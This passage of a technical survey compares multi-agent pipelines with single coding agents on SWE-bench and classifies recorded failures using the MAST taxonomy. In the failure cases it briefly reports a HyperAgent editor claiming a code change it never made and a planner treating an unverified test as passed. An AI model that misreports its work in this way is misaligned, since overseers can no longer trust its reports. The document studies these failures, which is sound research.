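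Many researchers use a smaller set to save money. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, made with OpenAI in 2024, has 500. Human reviewers checked that each task in the Verified set has a clear description and correct tests, and that it can be solved. Most of these tasks are small. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a results page from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, lists 194 tasks that take less than 15 minutes, 261 that take up to an hour and 45 that take longer.

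According to *SLR-Eval*, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4 percent to 79.2 percent by December 2025 and to 97 percent by September 2026. Vals AI now considers the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

Some of the tests are also faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 27.6 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. A system that scores 97 percent fails only 15 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of these 82 by writing fixes in the particular form that the tests expect. A model might do this by following a project's conventions closely, or because it saw the original fixes during training.

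### Role teams, fixed steps and a single agent on one issue

In MAGIS, a role team from 2024, a custodian looks for the relevant files, a manager turns the issue into tasks, a developer edits the code and a QA engineer reviews it. In the birthday example, much depends on whether the custodian finds `dates.py`.

Kumar, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForge*, use five roles, all played by GPT-4o. A run goes as follows.

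1. A search program compares the meaning of the issue with that of every file in the project and every task the team has solved before. It retrieves the five closest files and the five closest tasks.
2. The planner reads this material and writes a list of steps, each with an agent to carry it out and, where needed, a file to change.
3. The coder receives a step and its file, and writes a patch.
4. The tester reads the new code and the description of the step, and writes tests.
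5. A sandbox, an isolated environment without network access, runs the code and the tests. If anything fails, the debugger revises the code, up to three times.
6. The critic reads all the results and accepts or rejects the patch.

The issue mentions a form and a birthday, so the search is likely to retrieve `fields.py` but could miss `dates.py`. If the planner then names `fields.py` as the file to change, the team is unlikely to recover. The error message mentions `dates.py`, but the debugger receives only the current code and the error output, and the run never goes back to the planner. The coder may well add a special case for 29 February, and the tester, which has read that code, may write a test that accepts it. Choosing the wrong file or line was the most common problem in the 30 failed runs that Kumar and colleagues examined.

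Agentless, also from 2024, keeps the fixed order but drops the roles. An ordinary program takes the model through localisation, repair and validation. The model identifies the code the issue concerns and writes candidate patches for it, and the program checks them. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) cite Agentless in *SWE-TRACE* as evidence that a simple sequence like this can compete with agents. On the birthday issue, the validation step might reject a patch because the reminder test fails. But if the model did not identify the reminder code during localisation, the repair step cannot change it.

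SWE-agent gives one model a shell (a program that runs typed commands), an editor and search tools, and lets it decide what to do next. OpenHands is a broader open-source platform for such agents. An agent like this can enter 29 February itself, follow the error message to `dates.py`, search for other code that calls the helper, make the change and run the project's tests. When the reminder test fails, it can open that file too. Its designers did not have to foresee any of these steps. However, this freedom also leads to wasted steps. Han and colleagues note that recorded runs often contain repeated file reads, and tests that the agent reruns without having changed anything.

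### What AgentForge's roles contribute

AgentForge resolved 40.0 percent of the Lite tasks. A single GPT-4o call without tools resolved 14.0 percent, and a GPT-4o agent with tools and a ten-step limit resolved 12.0 percent. Kumar and colleagues also quote a published score of 18.1 percent for SWE-agent, which used a different model setup.

These baselines are weak. A single call cannot look anything up, and ten steps are very few for finding, editing and testing code in a large project. The agent with tools did worse than the model without them, which suggests that it was a poor baseline. A single agent with a better model could also replace the team. In *EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), SWE-agent resolved 40.8 percent of the issues in Lite using an open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B.

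Kumar and colleagues then removed one role at a time on 100 of the tasks.

| Configuration | Tasks resolved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All five roles | 42 |
| Without the critic | 38 |
| Without the debugger | 31 |
| Without the tester | 28 |
| Without the planner | 19 |
| Single call | 14 |

The paper names the loop between tester and debugger as the main source of the gain, but removing the planner hurt performance the most. The planner also reads the retrieved files and chooses which one to change. Without it, the coder probably has little idea where to work, so this result may reflect the value of finding the right code more than the value of planning.

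The debugger acts only when the tester's tests fail, so removing the tester disables both roles. The team solved 14 fewer tasks without the tester and 11 fewer without the debugger alone. Tests therefore helped little unless an agent could act on the results, much as in AgentCoder. The critic never edits code and could help only indirectly, for example by deciding which solutions go into the team's memory, so the four-task drop from removing it may be due to chance.

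The experiment supports running and repairing the code, but it does not show that five agents are the best way to do that, because a single agent with a terminal can also search, write tests and fix what fails.

### Which design reached the top, and how much the models improved

A single agent achieved the score of 97 percent. Vals AI ran Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model one tool, the bash command line. The SWE-bench team uses the same program to compare models and calls it "just a simple ReAct agent loop", in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

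Because 84 of the 88 entries on Vals AI's list use mini-SWE-agent, the list shows how much scores depend on the model when the agent stays the same, but not how a team of agents built on Claude Opus 5 would perform. The scores range from 7.8 percent for Command A, an older Cohere model, to 97.0 percent. For two models, the list also includes other agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

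| Model | Agent | Resolved (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 76.4 | $1.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8 | $0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.0 | $1.29 |
| GPT-5 | mini-SWE-agent | 69.0 | $0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6 | $1.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4 | $0.65 |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2 | $1.13 |
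| GPT-5.6 Sol | mini-SWE-agent | 96.2 | $1.15 |

Stronger models account for most of the recent rise in scores. Replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 5 in the same agent added 20.6 points, and replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol added 27.2. Changing the agent but keeping the same model moved the score by at most 6.4 points. The simplest agent scored highest in both comparisons but also cost the most.

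The early part of the rise is harder to split between tools and better models, because systems gained both at about the same time. The two causes also overlap, because developers now train models on long records of agents searching, editing and testing. A newer model may therefore already follow steps that designers once had to build into a pipeline.

### The agent-scaling study

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) is the broadest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team. The 2026 version covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, either a single agent or one kind of team, and one of six benchmarks.

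- In an independent team, three agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator gives work to three agents and checks what they return, for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also send each other messages.

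All the systems had the same prompts and tools, and the researchers report matching the budget at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. That match does not seem to cover all the tokens used. The single agent and the centralised team had almost the same overall success rate (46.6 and 46.3 percent), yet the researchers report about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent, which implies that the team used about three times as many tokens. If the budgets did differ, the difference favoured the teams.

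Results varied widely between benchmarks. On financial research questions, where one agent could study the news while another read company filings, the centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, the independent team lowered the success rate from 56.8 to 17.0 percent. Each step of that task depends on the one before, and teams spent their effort on invented subtasks, such as having one agent check an inventory that every agent could already see.

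On SWE-bench Verified, all four teams did slightly worse than the single agent on average. The table gives the percentage of tasks resolved.

| Model | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 5 | 25 | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15 | 40 | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40 | 45 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 40 | 35 | 35 | 45 |
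| GPT-5 | 65 | 55 | 60 | 70 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 50 | 55 | 45 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 55 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 60 | 75 | 80 | 75 |
| Average | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 51.1 |

The losses range from 2 to 15 percent of the single agent's score, or about 1 to 8 points, but the averages combine gains for some models with losses for others. The centralised team raised the average for the three weakest models from 20.0 to 36.7 percent and lowered it for the other six from 68.3 to 57.5 percent.

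### Where the 45 percent threshold comes from

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts a system's score from 19 terms, such as the capability of the language model and the number of tools. Leaving aside the smaller terms, the number of agents enters as

(0.040 − 0.236·P)·A

where P is the single agent's score and A is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents. Both are in standard deviations from their averages. Adding agents raises the prediction only while the bracket is positive, which requires P to be less than 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17. Converted back, this is a single-agent score of about 45 percent.

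The researchers checked this rule on 16 pairings of a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In 15 of them, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. It was wrong only for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, by one task.

The exact figure is much less certain than the general pattern. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, a range wide enough to move the threshold a long way in either direction. The 0.236 is also less certain than it first appears, because the data come from only six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues allow for this, its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105. The single agent's own score remains significant, but that alone shows only that systems do better where the single agent does better.

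The full model has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains a little over a third of the variation in scores it was not fitted to. A version with only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The rule also has exceptions. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent averaged 34.4 percent, well below the threshold, but the centralised team scored only 27.8 percent.

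Each configuration ran on only 20 SWE-bench tasks, so one task is worth five points and a typical score is uncertain by about 20 points either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70 percent as a single agent on these 20 tasks, but 54.4 percent on all 500 tasks in Vals AI's tests, which used a different agent. The pattern across nine models is more reliable than any single score in the table.

The study is best known for its estimate that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, since an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the answer. These figures come from an analysis of the tokens in recorded runs and reflect the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how much more often teams fail. On SWE-bench Verified, the independent team failed 55.6 percent of the tasks and the single agent 47.8 percent, a ratio of 1.16.

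None of the four teams consists of an analyst, a coder and a tester working in a set order. The centralised team is the closest, because its orchestrator divides the work and checks it. The independent team is a poor model of any software team, because it joins three patches without comparing them, which is an odd way to fix a bug. The one direct test of analyst, coder and tester roles on existing projects used the OpenCollab software and was too small to be conclusive.

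### The threshold in other experiments

Hu and colleagues compared their versions of MetaGPT and ChatDev with a single SWE-agent on SWE-bench, using the same three models for each. The table shows the percentage of tasks resolved.

| Benchmark and model | Single SWE-agent | MetaGPT | ChatDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0 | 29.7 | 20.3 |
| Lite, Qwen3-235B | 36.3 | 42.9 | 32.0 |
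| Lite, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 40.8 | 39.7 | 36.0 |
| Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6 | 40.9 | 26.1 |
| Verified, Qwen3-235B | 50.2 | 44.3 | 31.2 |
| Verified, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 56.4 | 43.8 | 36.2 |

MetaGPT scored about seven points higher than the single agent wherever the single agent scored below 37 percent, and up to 12.6 points lower where it scored above 40. This crossover is close to Kim and colleagues' threshold, and it comes from a real fixed-role pipeline. ChatDev scored lower than the single agent every time, so a weak single agent does not guarantee that a team will help. The comparison does not hold the number of tokens equal.

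A condition from the AgentForge paper suggests why the advantage should shrink as models improve. If role i fails with probability pᵢ and a single agent fails with probability p, a team whose n roles must all succeed does better only when

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) > 1 − p

In a pipeline with five equally reliable roles, each role must succeed at least 67 percent of the time for the pipeline to match a single agent that resolves 14 percent of tasks. The required rate rises to 87 percent if the single agent resolves half of tasks, and to 99.4 percent if it resolves 97 percent. Teams with a repair loop can tolerate lower rates because one role can correct another's mistake, but every extra handoff still becomes harder to justify as single agents improve.

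Outside programming, the threshold has held up less well. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested it on about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations. Their team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. In the main analysis, the team scored 28 points lower than a single agent on average. It also scored 13 and 22 points lower in the two cases where the threshold predicts a benefit from using a team.

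However, the team had a serious handicap because its orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and about three quarters of the orchestrator's orders to change data were not carried out exactly as written. An analyst who plans a change without seeing the code is in much the same position. Yang and Shi also point out that a gain measured against its own baseline tends to fall as the baseline rises, because a single-agent score that is low by chance makes the team look better. This probably exaggerates the pattern in both SWE-bench tables, but it can hardly explain why all four teams resolved at least 25 percent of the tasks with GPT-5 nano, compared with 5 percent for the single agent.

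### The case for a pipeline

A pipeline's token use is easier to predict than a single agent's. AgentForge used about 18,700 tokens per task on average, while most of the single agents on Vals AI's list used between half a million and three million. Once AgentForge's planner has written the steps, the limit of three repairs caps the tokens used on each step. A token limit can cap a single agent's use, but may stop it halfway through a change.

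Predictable pipelines are not necessarily cheaper, though. Kumar and colleagues report that AgentForge cost 14 cents per task with GPT-4o, though their token counts and quoted prices imply about 9 cents. In September 2026, a single agent running GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 93.0 percent of the Verified tasks at 4 cents per task, and one running GLM 5.3 Flash resolved 92.0 percent at 2 cents. A pipeline built on these models might cost even less, but the single agents leave few failures for it to fix.

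Separate stages also make the work easier to inspect. A project's lead developer could read AgentForge's plan, see that it changes only `fields.py`, and correct it before the coder starts. Users can also ask a single agent for a plan, but the agent may depart from it, and finding where it went wrong in a million-token record can be hard. This seems a good reason to use a pipeline when someone must approve each stage, although none of these studies measured whether reviewers catch more mistakes that way.

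The evidence for using teams of agents is best for weaker models. AgentForge started from a baseline of 14 percent, MetaGPT helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and teams helped the smallest models in the agent-scaling study. Kumar and colleagues predict, but did not test, that a 7-billion-parameter model that can run its code will outperform a 70-billion-parameter model that cannot. The argument for teams applies to fewer models each year, since many inexpensive models now score far above 45 percent as single agents.

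EvoMAS has the strongest result for a team with the same token budget as a single agent. Its teams resolved 79.1 percent of SWE-bench Verified and the single agent resolved 71.4 percent, both using Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 31 million tokens. However, EvoMAS adapts its teams to each task rather than using a fixed pipeline. It runs several team designs from a pool and has a language model judge the results. It then changes the designs, for example by rewriting a role's instructions or connecting the agents differently, and keeps the best one. Some of the resulting designs had about 70 percent fewer agents.

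The single agent in that comparison used its token budget by running in a loop, which may be inefficient. In the same experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looping raised token use from 2.3 to 29 million and left the score unchanged at 33.6 percent. Selecting the best of ten attempts by the single agent gave 37.8 percent for 40 million tokens, while EvoMAS scored 42.7 percent with 29 million. Hu and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a team can make better use of a large budget, at least when the system can redesign the team for each task. However, part of the advantage with Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have come from Claude 4 Sonnet, the stronger model that designed the teams.

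Another approach is to train small models to work as single agents. Han and colleagues did this with models of 4 and 30 billion parameters, using examples built from planted bugs. At each step of an example, a larger model proposed several next actions under the headings localise, inspect, edit, validate and summarise. A checking program, given the bug's location, then picked the most useful one. The headings resemble the stages of a pipeline, but their order depends on the result of each step.

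## What goes wrong in recorded runs

Success rates show how often a team of agents fails. To find out why, researchers read traces, the full records of what the agents wrote and did. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 traces from seven systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, and sorted the failures into types. About half of the traces come from software tasks, and the rest from mathematics, general questions and the use of apps and websites.

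The systems failed 41 to 86.7 percent of their tasks in benchmark runs, and the benchmarks differed between systems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) incorrectly cites this range as the failure rate "in production".

### How the taxonomy was made

Six experts began with 150 traces from five of the systems. A trace averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on the work. They started without a list of failure types, noted each problem, compared it with problems in other systems, and stopped when further traces produced no new types. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three groups.

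Three annotators then tested the definitions in three rounds of five traces each. They labelled the traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Cemri and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 in the final rounds, after spending about ten hours resolving disagreements, so new annotators might agree less. On two systems that were not used to write the definitions, kappa was 0.79.

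OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection, using the definitions and some worked examples. Its labels matched the experts' 94 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77 percent of the failures that the experts had marked, and the experts agreed with 83 percent of the failures it reported. High overall agreement is easy to reach because most failure modes are absent from most traces. These figures imply that only about 16 percent of the possible labels were positive, so a labeller that never reported a failure would have matched the experts about 84 percent of the time. The labels are good enough to compare large groups of traces but less reliable for any single run.

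### The 14 failure modes

System design accounts for 44.2 percent of the recorded failures, misalignment between agents for 32.35 percent and task verification for 23.5 percent.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating finished steps | 15.7 |
| System design | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4 |
| System design | Disobeying the task | 11.8 |
| System design | Losing the conversation history | 2.8 |
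| System design | Disobeying the role | 1.5 |
| Misalignment | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2 |
| Misalignment | Drifting away from the task | 7.4 |
| Misalignment | Not asking for clarification | 6.8 |
| Misalignment | Restarting the conversation | 2.2 |
| Misalignment | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9 |
| Misalignment | Withholding information | 0.85 |
| Verification | Checking incorrectly | 9.1 |
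| Verification | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2 |
| Verification | Stopping early | 6.2 |

The shares add up to 100 percent, so they describe failures rather than runs, which can each contain several failures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives different figures for the three groups, 41.77, 36.94 and 21.30 percent, apparently from an earlier version of the study with far fewer traces.

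The group names involve some interpretation. An agent may disobey the task because its role was badly designed, the user's request was vague, or the model is poor at following instructions. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge all three causes but still place this failure mode under system design.

MAST also leaves out many practical faults. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared MAST with a taxonomy of 65 fault types, based partly on problems that developers had reported on GitHub while building and maintaining such systems. About 63 percent of the GitHub cases belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST, although MAST distinguished more finely between problems of coordination between agents.

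### Cases from software teams

A user asked ChatDev for the word game Wordle with a new five-letter word each day, but the program chose its words from a short fixed list. When the user explicitly ruled out a fixed list, ChatDev used one again and added new errors, clearly disobeying the task. ChatDev's chief product officer disobeyed its role by ending a discussion without the agreement of the chief executive, who was supposed to have the final say.

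Repetition depends heavily on the system. In 100 runs with an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, ChatDev repeated finished steps in 96 and failed to recognise when to stop in 94. The figures for MetaGPT with the same model were 35 and 3. ChatDev's agents talk until they agree, which probably gives them more chances to repeat themselves than MetaGPT's agents, which pass on documents.

Two cases come from HyperAgent, a team with a planner, a navigator, an editor and an executor, working on existing projects. While the team was fixing a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, the executor warned that some test output was "just an example", but the planner ignored the warning and treated the test as passed. In the other case, the editor announced a change to the web framework Flask that it had not made, and the executor discovered the problem when it ran a test. Cemri and colleagues label the editor's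 failure as stopping early.

Chess programs show what a superficial check can miss. ChatDev produced one that compiled and passed its review phases but had bugs during play, because no agent had checked it against the rules of chess. In a MetaGPT run, the coder implemented moves only for pawns and left a comment to add the other pieces later. The pawn code was also wrong. White pawns start on row 1, but the code allowed their two-square first move only from row 6, which would take them off the board. The tester's first tests tried one legal move for each of several other pieces and did not check whether the program rejected illegal moves.

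When both systems used GPT-4o on the same 100 programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60 to 68 percent fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups of failures, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Cemri and colleagues suggest that MetaGPT's written procedures keep agents on task, while ChatDev's separate review and test phases catch more errors.

### Two repairs to ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs, both with GPT-4o. First, they rewrote the role instructions so that only the senior agent could end a conversation and the tester had to look for special cases specific to the task. Second, they changed the workflow to let work return to earlier phases until the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied all the reviews, or until it reached a limit. The table gives success rates in percent.

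| Version | 32 small programs | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original ChatDev | 25.0 | 89.6 |
| New role instructions | 34.4 | 90.3 |
| New workflow | 40.6 | 91.5 |

The new workflow solved 13 of the 32 programs, compared with 8 for the original. The gain is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. Even if all five changed results were improvements, two equally good workflows would produce five changes in the same direction about 6 percent of the time. Returning to earlier phases also takes more model calls, so part of the gain may come from extra computation. The new workflow still failed 19 tasks from a set that included a body mass index calculator, and Cemri and colleagues do not consider the improvement substantial.

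Replacing a two-agent system for mathematics with a solver, a coder and a verifier raised GPT-4o's score from 84.25 to 88.83 percent. A better prompt for the original two agents raised it to 89.00 percent, so the gain did not require a third role.

### Would better models be enough?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove all these failures, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. Their repairs show that a better design can help even with the same model, but do not show how much a better model alone would help.

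The study's runs with open models provide some evidence on this. The next table totals the occurrences of the failure modes in each group over 100 runs, so one run can be counted several times.

| Group | ChatDev, CodeLlama 7B | ChatDev, Qwen 32B | MetaGPT, CodeLlama 7B | MetaGPT, Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 361 | 230 | 304 | 51 |
| Misalignment | 279 | 34 | 139 | 32 |
| Verification | 161 | 29 | 137 | 130 |
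| Total | 801 | 293 | 580 | 213 |

Replacing the weak CodeLlama model with the much better Qwen model removed 63 percent of the failures in each system. ChatDev's remaining failures were mostly repetition and failure to stop when it should have, while MetaGPT had almost as many verification failures as before. This supports a moderate version of the claim, in which a better model removes most failures and the system's design affects which ones remain.

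Newer models show a similar pattern. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to two Gemini 3 models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three runs of each. Both ran in Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs specialised agents. The cheaper model solved 18 percent of the tasks, and verification was the main problem in 86 percent of its failed runs. The stronger model, which also used more reasoning, solved 62 percent. That gain is far larger than any from the repairs to ChatDev.

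Design still mattered when the cheaper model did the work and could receive advice from the stronger one. With advice at random moments, it solved 28 percent of the tasks. A controller that had learned when to ask for advice, using signals such as error messages, raised this to 48 percent with only slightly more advice. In 58 percent of the runs that still failed, the main problem was ignored advice, which makes up only 1.9 percent of failures in the original MAST data. Human reviewers confirmed that the advice in these cases was relevant and had reached the cheaper model. Better timing had fixed many verification failures but exposed a problem that a single model would not have.

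The conjecture looks too pessimistic as a forecast of success rates, at least for coding. A single agent with a very simple design, running a 2026 model, resolves 97 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Better models may reduce the need for good teamwork without making teamwork reliable.

### How errors compound

Suppose a pipeline has five stages, each of which is right 95 percent of the time. If errors are independent and no later stage catches them, the chance that the final program is right is

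0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

The pipeline therefore fails almost one task in four, although each stage fails only one in twenty. Now suppose that a tester checks the final program against the user's request, and let e be the share of wrong programs that the tester catches and the team then repairs. The chance of success becomes

0.95^5 + (1 − 0.95^5)·e

The table shows the result with e = 0.8 and no false alarms, along with some other places to put the check.

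| What the team checks | Final programs that are right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% |
| The first stage only | 81% |
| The final program, against the analyst's plan | 91% |
| The final program, against the user's request | 95% |
| Every stage | 95% |

One effective check at the end catches about as many errors as five checks along the way, because it covers every stage. It catches fewer if the tester compares the program with the plan, since the program may follow a mistaken plan perfectly.

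But an e of 0.8 is hard to reach. If the tester detects 80 percent of wrong programs and the coder repairs 40 percent of those, e is 0.32 and the success rate is about 85 percent. If the only check were whether the chess program compiles, e would be close to zero for errors in the rules.

Real errors are not independent either, because roles played by the same model tend to share misreadings. Errors therefore cluster in fewer runs, so more than 77 percent of runs may be error-free, but the tester is also likely to miss more of the errors that do occur. Errors also compound across a single agent's steps, so the calculation is a stronger reason to add good checks than to avoid teams.

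### Recovery from errors

The calculation is too pessimistic when agents correct their mistakes. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) used a model to search 1,828 traces, more than half of them from the MAST collection, for local errors that did not by themselves decide the outcome of a run. The model found such errors in 54.3 percent of the successful runs and 75.2 percent of the failed ones. All 223 coding runs, which used HyperAgent on SWE-bench, failed, with an average of 3.5 local errors per run.

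Across all tasks, the agent that made an error corrected it in 20.3 percent of cases and worked around it in another 14.3 percent. An orchestrator intervened in 9.8 percent. Another ordinary team member repaired the error in only 1.4 percent, as when a MetaGPT reviewer corrected tests that would have crashed. About 17.6 percent of the errors remained and affected later work, and most of the rest were trivial. The 1.4 percent figure is very low, given that the main reason for a separate tester is to catch other agents' mistakes. However, few of these systems had a tester like those in coding pipelines, so the figure may not apply to those pipelines.

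The researchers also restarted runs at an error, replaced the faulty step with a correction from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and let the team continue. This fixed 47.2 percent of MetaGPT's failed runs, compared with 1.0 percent when restarting without a correction. For ChatDev, the figures were 35.8 and 8.0 percent. The result may not apply to code, because both teams were answering general knowledge questions. On such questions, a correction from a stronger model might supply the answer itself.

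Pitre, Hou and colleagues studied 3,211 failed debates, some of them about programming problems from MBPP and LiveCodeBench, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). They found that agents failed to recover from or correct an error in 94.9 percent of these debates. This is partly true by definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct something. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative, although it left out the coding tasks. Reasoning errors appeared in 35 percent of both successful and failed debates, but recovery failures appeared in 37 percent of the successful ones and 94 percent of the failed ones. Giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on failures. Pitre and colleagues caution that their debates do not fully represent software development, where agents also interact through files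 and tools.

### Finding the agent responsible

To repair a team of agents, developers need to know which agent caused a failure and at which step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes a failure to the step at which it becomes inevitable, which is not always the first visible mistake. If a coder writes a bug that the tester is supposed to catch, the run can still succeed until the tester approves the code, so the failure is attributed to the tester's step.

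They applied this rule to 220 failed runs, including 44 by SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, where its planning, editing and other functions take the place of team members. Even experts found the task hard. Their agreement before discussion, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa), was 0.72 for the responsible part and 0.64 for the step.

An automatic investigator was given the correct result and could search the full trace. It identified the part responsible in 28 of the 44 coding runs, but the exact step in only 13. When it could also restart runs to test possible causes, it identified the exact step in 15. The decisive steps in SWE-agent's runs mostly came early, which fits the earlier finding that choosing the wrong file can ruin a repair before any coding begins.

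The decisive step is harder to find in long traces. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to map how the steps depended on each other, then a second model to test possible corrections. On Who&When, an older benchmark of web and reasoning tasks, this method found the decisive step in 47.6 percent of traces in a group that averaged about 9 steps, but in 24.1 percent in a group that averaged about 52.

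Better records also make faults easier to trace. Many logs contain only what each agent wrote, so an investigator cannot tell whether a coder ignored a requirement or never received it. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from their traces, the investigator's accuracy in identifying the responsible part fell from 66 to 54 percent, and accuracy in identifying the step fell from 30 to 17 percent. Developers who want to find faults in a pipeline should therefore save every prompt along with every reply.

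## Dividing a large project among planners, parallel coders and reviewers

A fixed-role pipeline divides the work on one change by job, so the analyst, coder and tester all have to understand the same code. Newer systems for large projects divide the project itself and give each piece to an agent that can plan, code and test with a terminal and the project's files. These systems still have roles, but for practical reasons. Several coders can work at the same time, and starting a new conversation for each piece keeps the history short when the whole project would not fit in one context window. A reviewer that did not write the code can also check it more independently.

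The size of the team can also depend on the project. ChatDev 2.0 lets the user arrange the agents, and some models now arrange agents themselves. According to the developer's announcement, quoted by Willison, Kimi K2.5 creates and directs a "swarm" of agents without predefined roles. The developer reports that, at best, the swarm finishes 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that models trained for teamwork would replace teams built from prompts.

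### From a plan to a merged project

These systems often rely on Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. A branch is a separate line of changes, and a worktree is a folder that holds one branch, so each agent can edit its own copy of the project without disturbing the others. A commit records a set of changes, and a merge combines two branches. If both branches changed the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict, which someone has to resolve.

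In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) used these operations to build CAID, a system with one manager agent and several engineer agents.

1. The manager studies the project and draws up a dependency graph, which records which units of work need which others.
2. It assigns units that are ready to the engineers, with the files, the functions to write and their expected behaviour. Closely connected files go to the same engineer.
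3. Each engineer writes its code in its own worktree, runs the relevant tests, fixes what fails and commits the result.
4. The manager merges the commit into the main branch. If there is a conflict, the engineer that made the commit fetches the latest main branch, resolves the conflict and submits again.
5. The manager updates the graph and gives the engineer its next unit.
6. When all units are in the main branch or the budget runs out, the manager does a final review and submits the project.

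A unit v is ready at round t if the main branch already contains everything it depends on:

Ready_t(v) ⟺ u ∈ C_t for every edge u → v

Here C_t is the set of units merged so far, and an edge u → v means that v depends on u. The rule limits how much time parallel work can save. Suppose a project has eight units that take an hour each, and the longest chain of dependencies contains four of them. Eight coders would still need four hours, and two coders might finish in the same time.

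In CAID's main version, the engineers check their own work and the manager does not read the code in detail at each step. Other systems add a fresh reviewer that sees the change but not the coder's conversation history, much as AgentCoder hides the code from its test designer. Geng and Neubig tested a similar setup on eight projects, with the manager reviewing each engineer's code before merging it. The share of tests passed rose from 55.1 to 60.2 percent, and the run took 64 percent longer. But because the manager had written the assignments, it was less independent than a fresh reviewer and might repeat its own misreading of the project.

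### Two modules that merge cleanly and then fail

Separate worktrees prevent agents from overwriting each other's files, but the agents' code may still be incompatible. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lookup function that returns a list when the code calling it expects a dictionary.

Suppose a sports club wants reminder emails. One coder writes `find_members(team)` in `members.py`, and another writes `mailer.py`, which uses it. The plan says only that the function returns the team's members with their email addresses. The two coders make different choices:

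- The function returns a list of pairs, `[("ana", "ana@example.org")]`.
- The mailer looks up `find_members(team)["ana"]`, which works only if the function returns a dictionary, `{"ana": "ana@example.org"}`.

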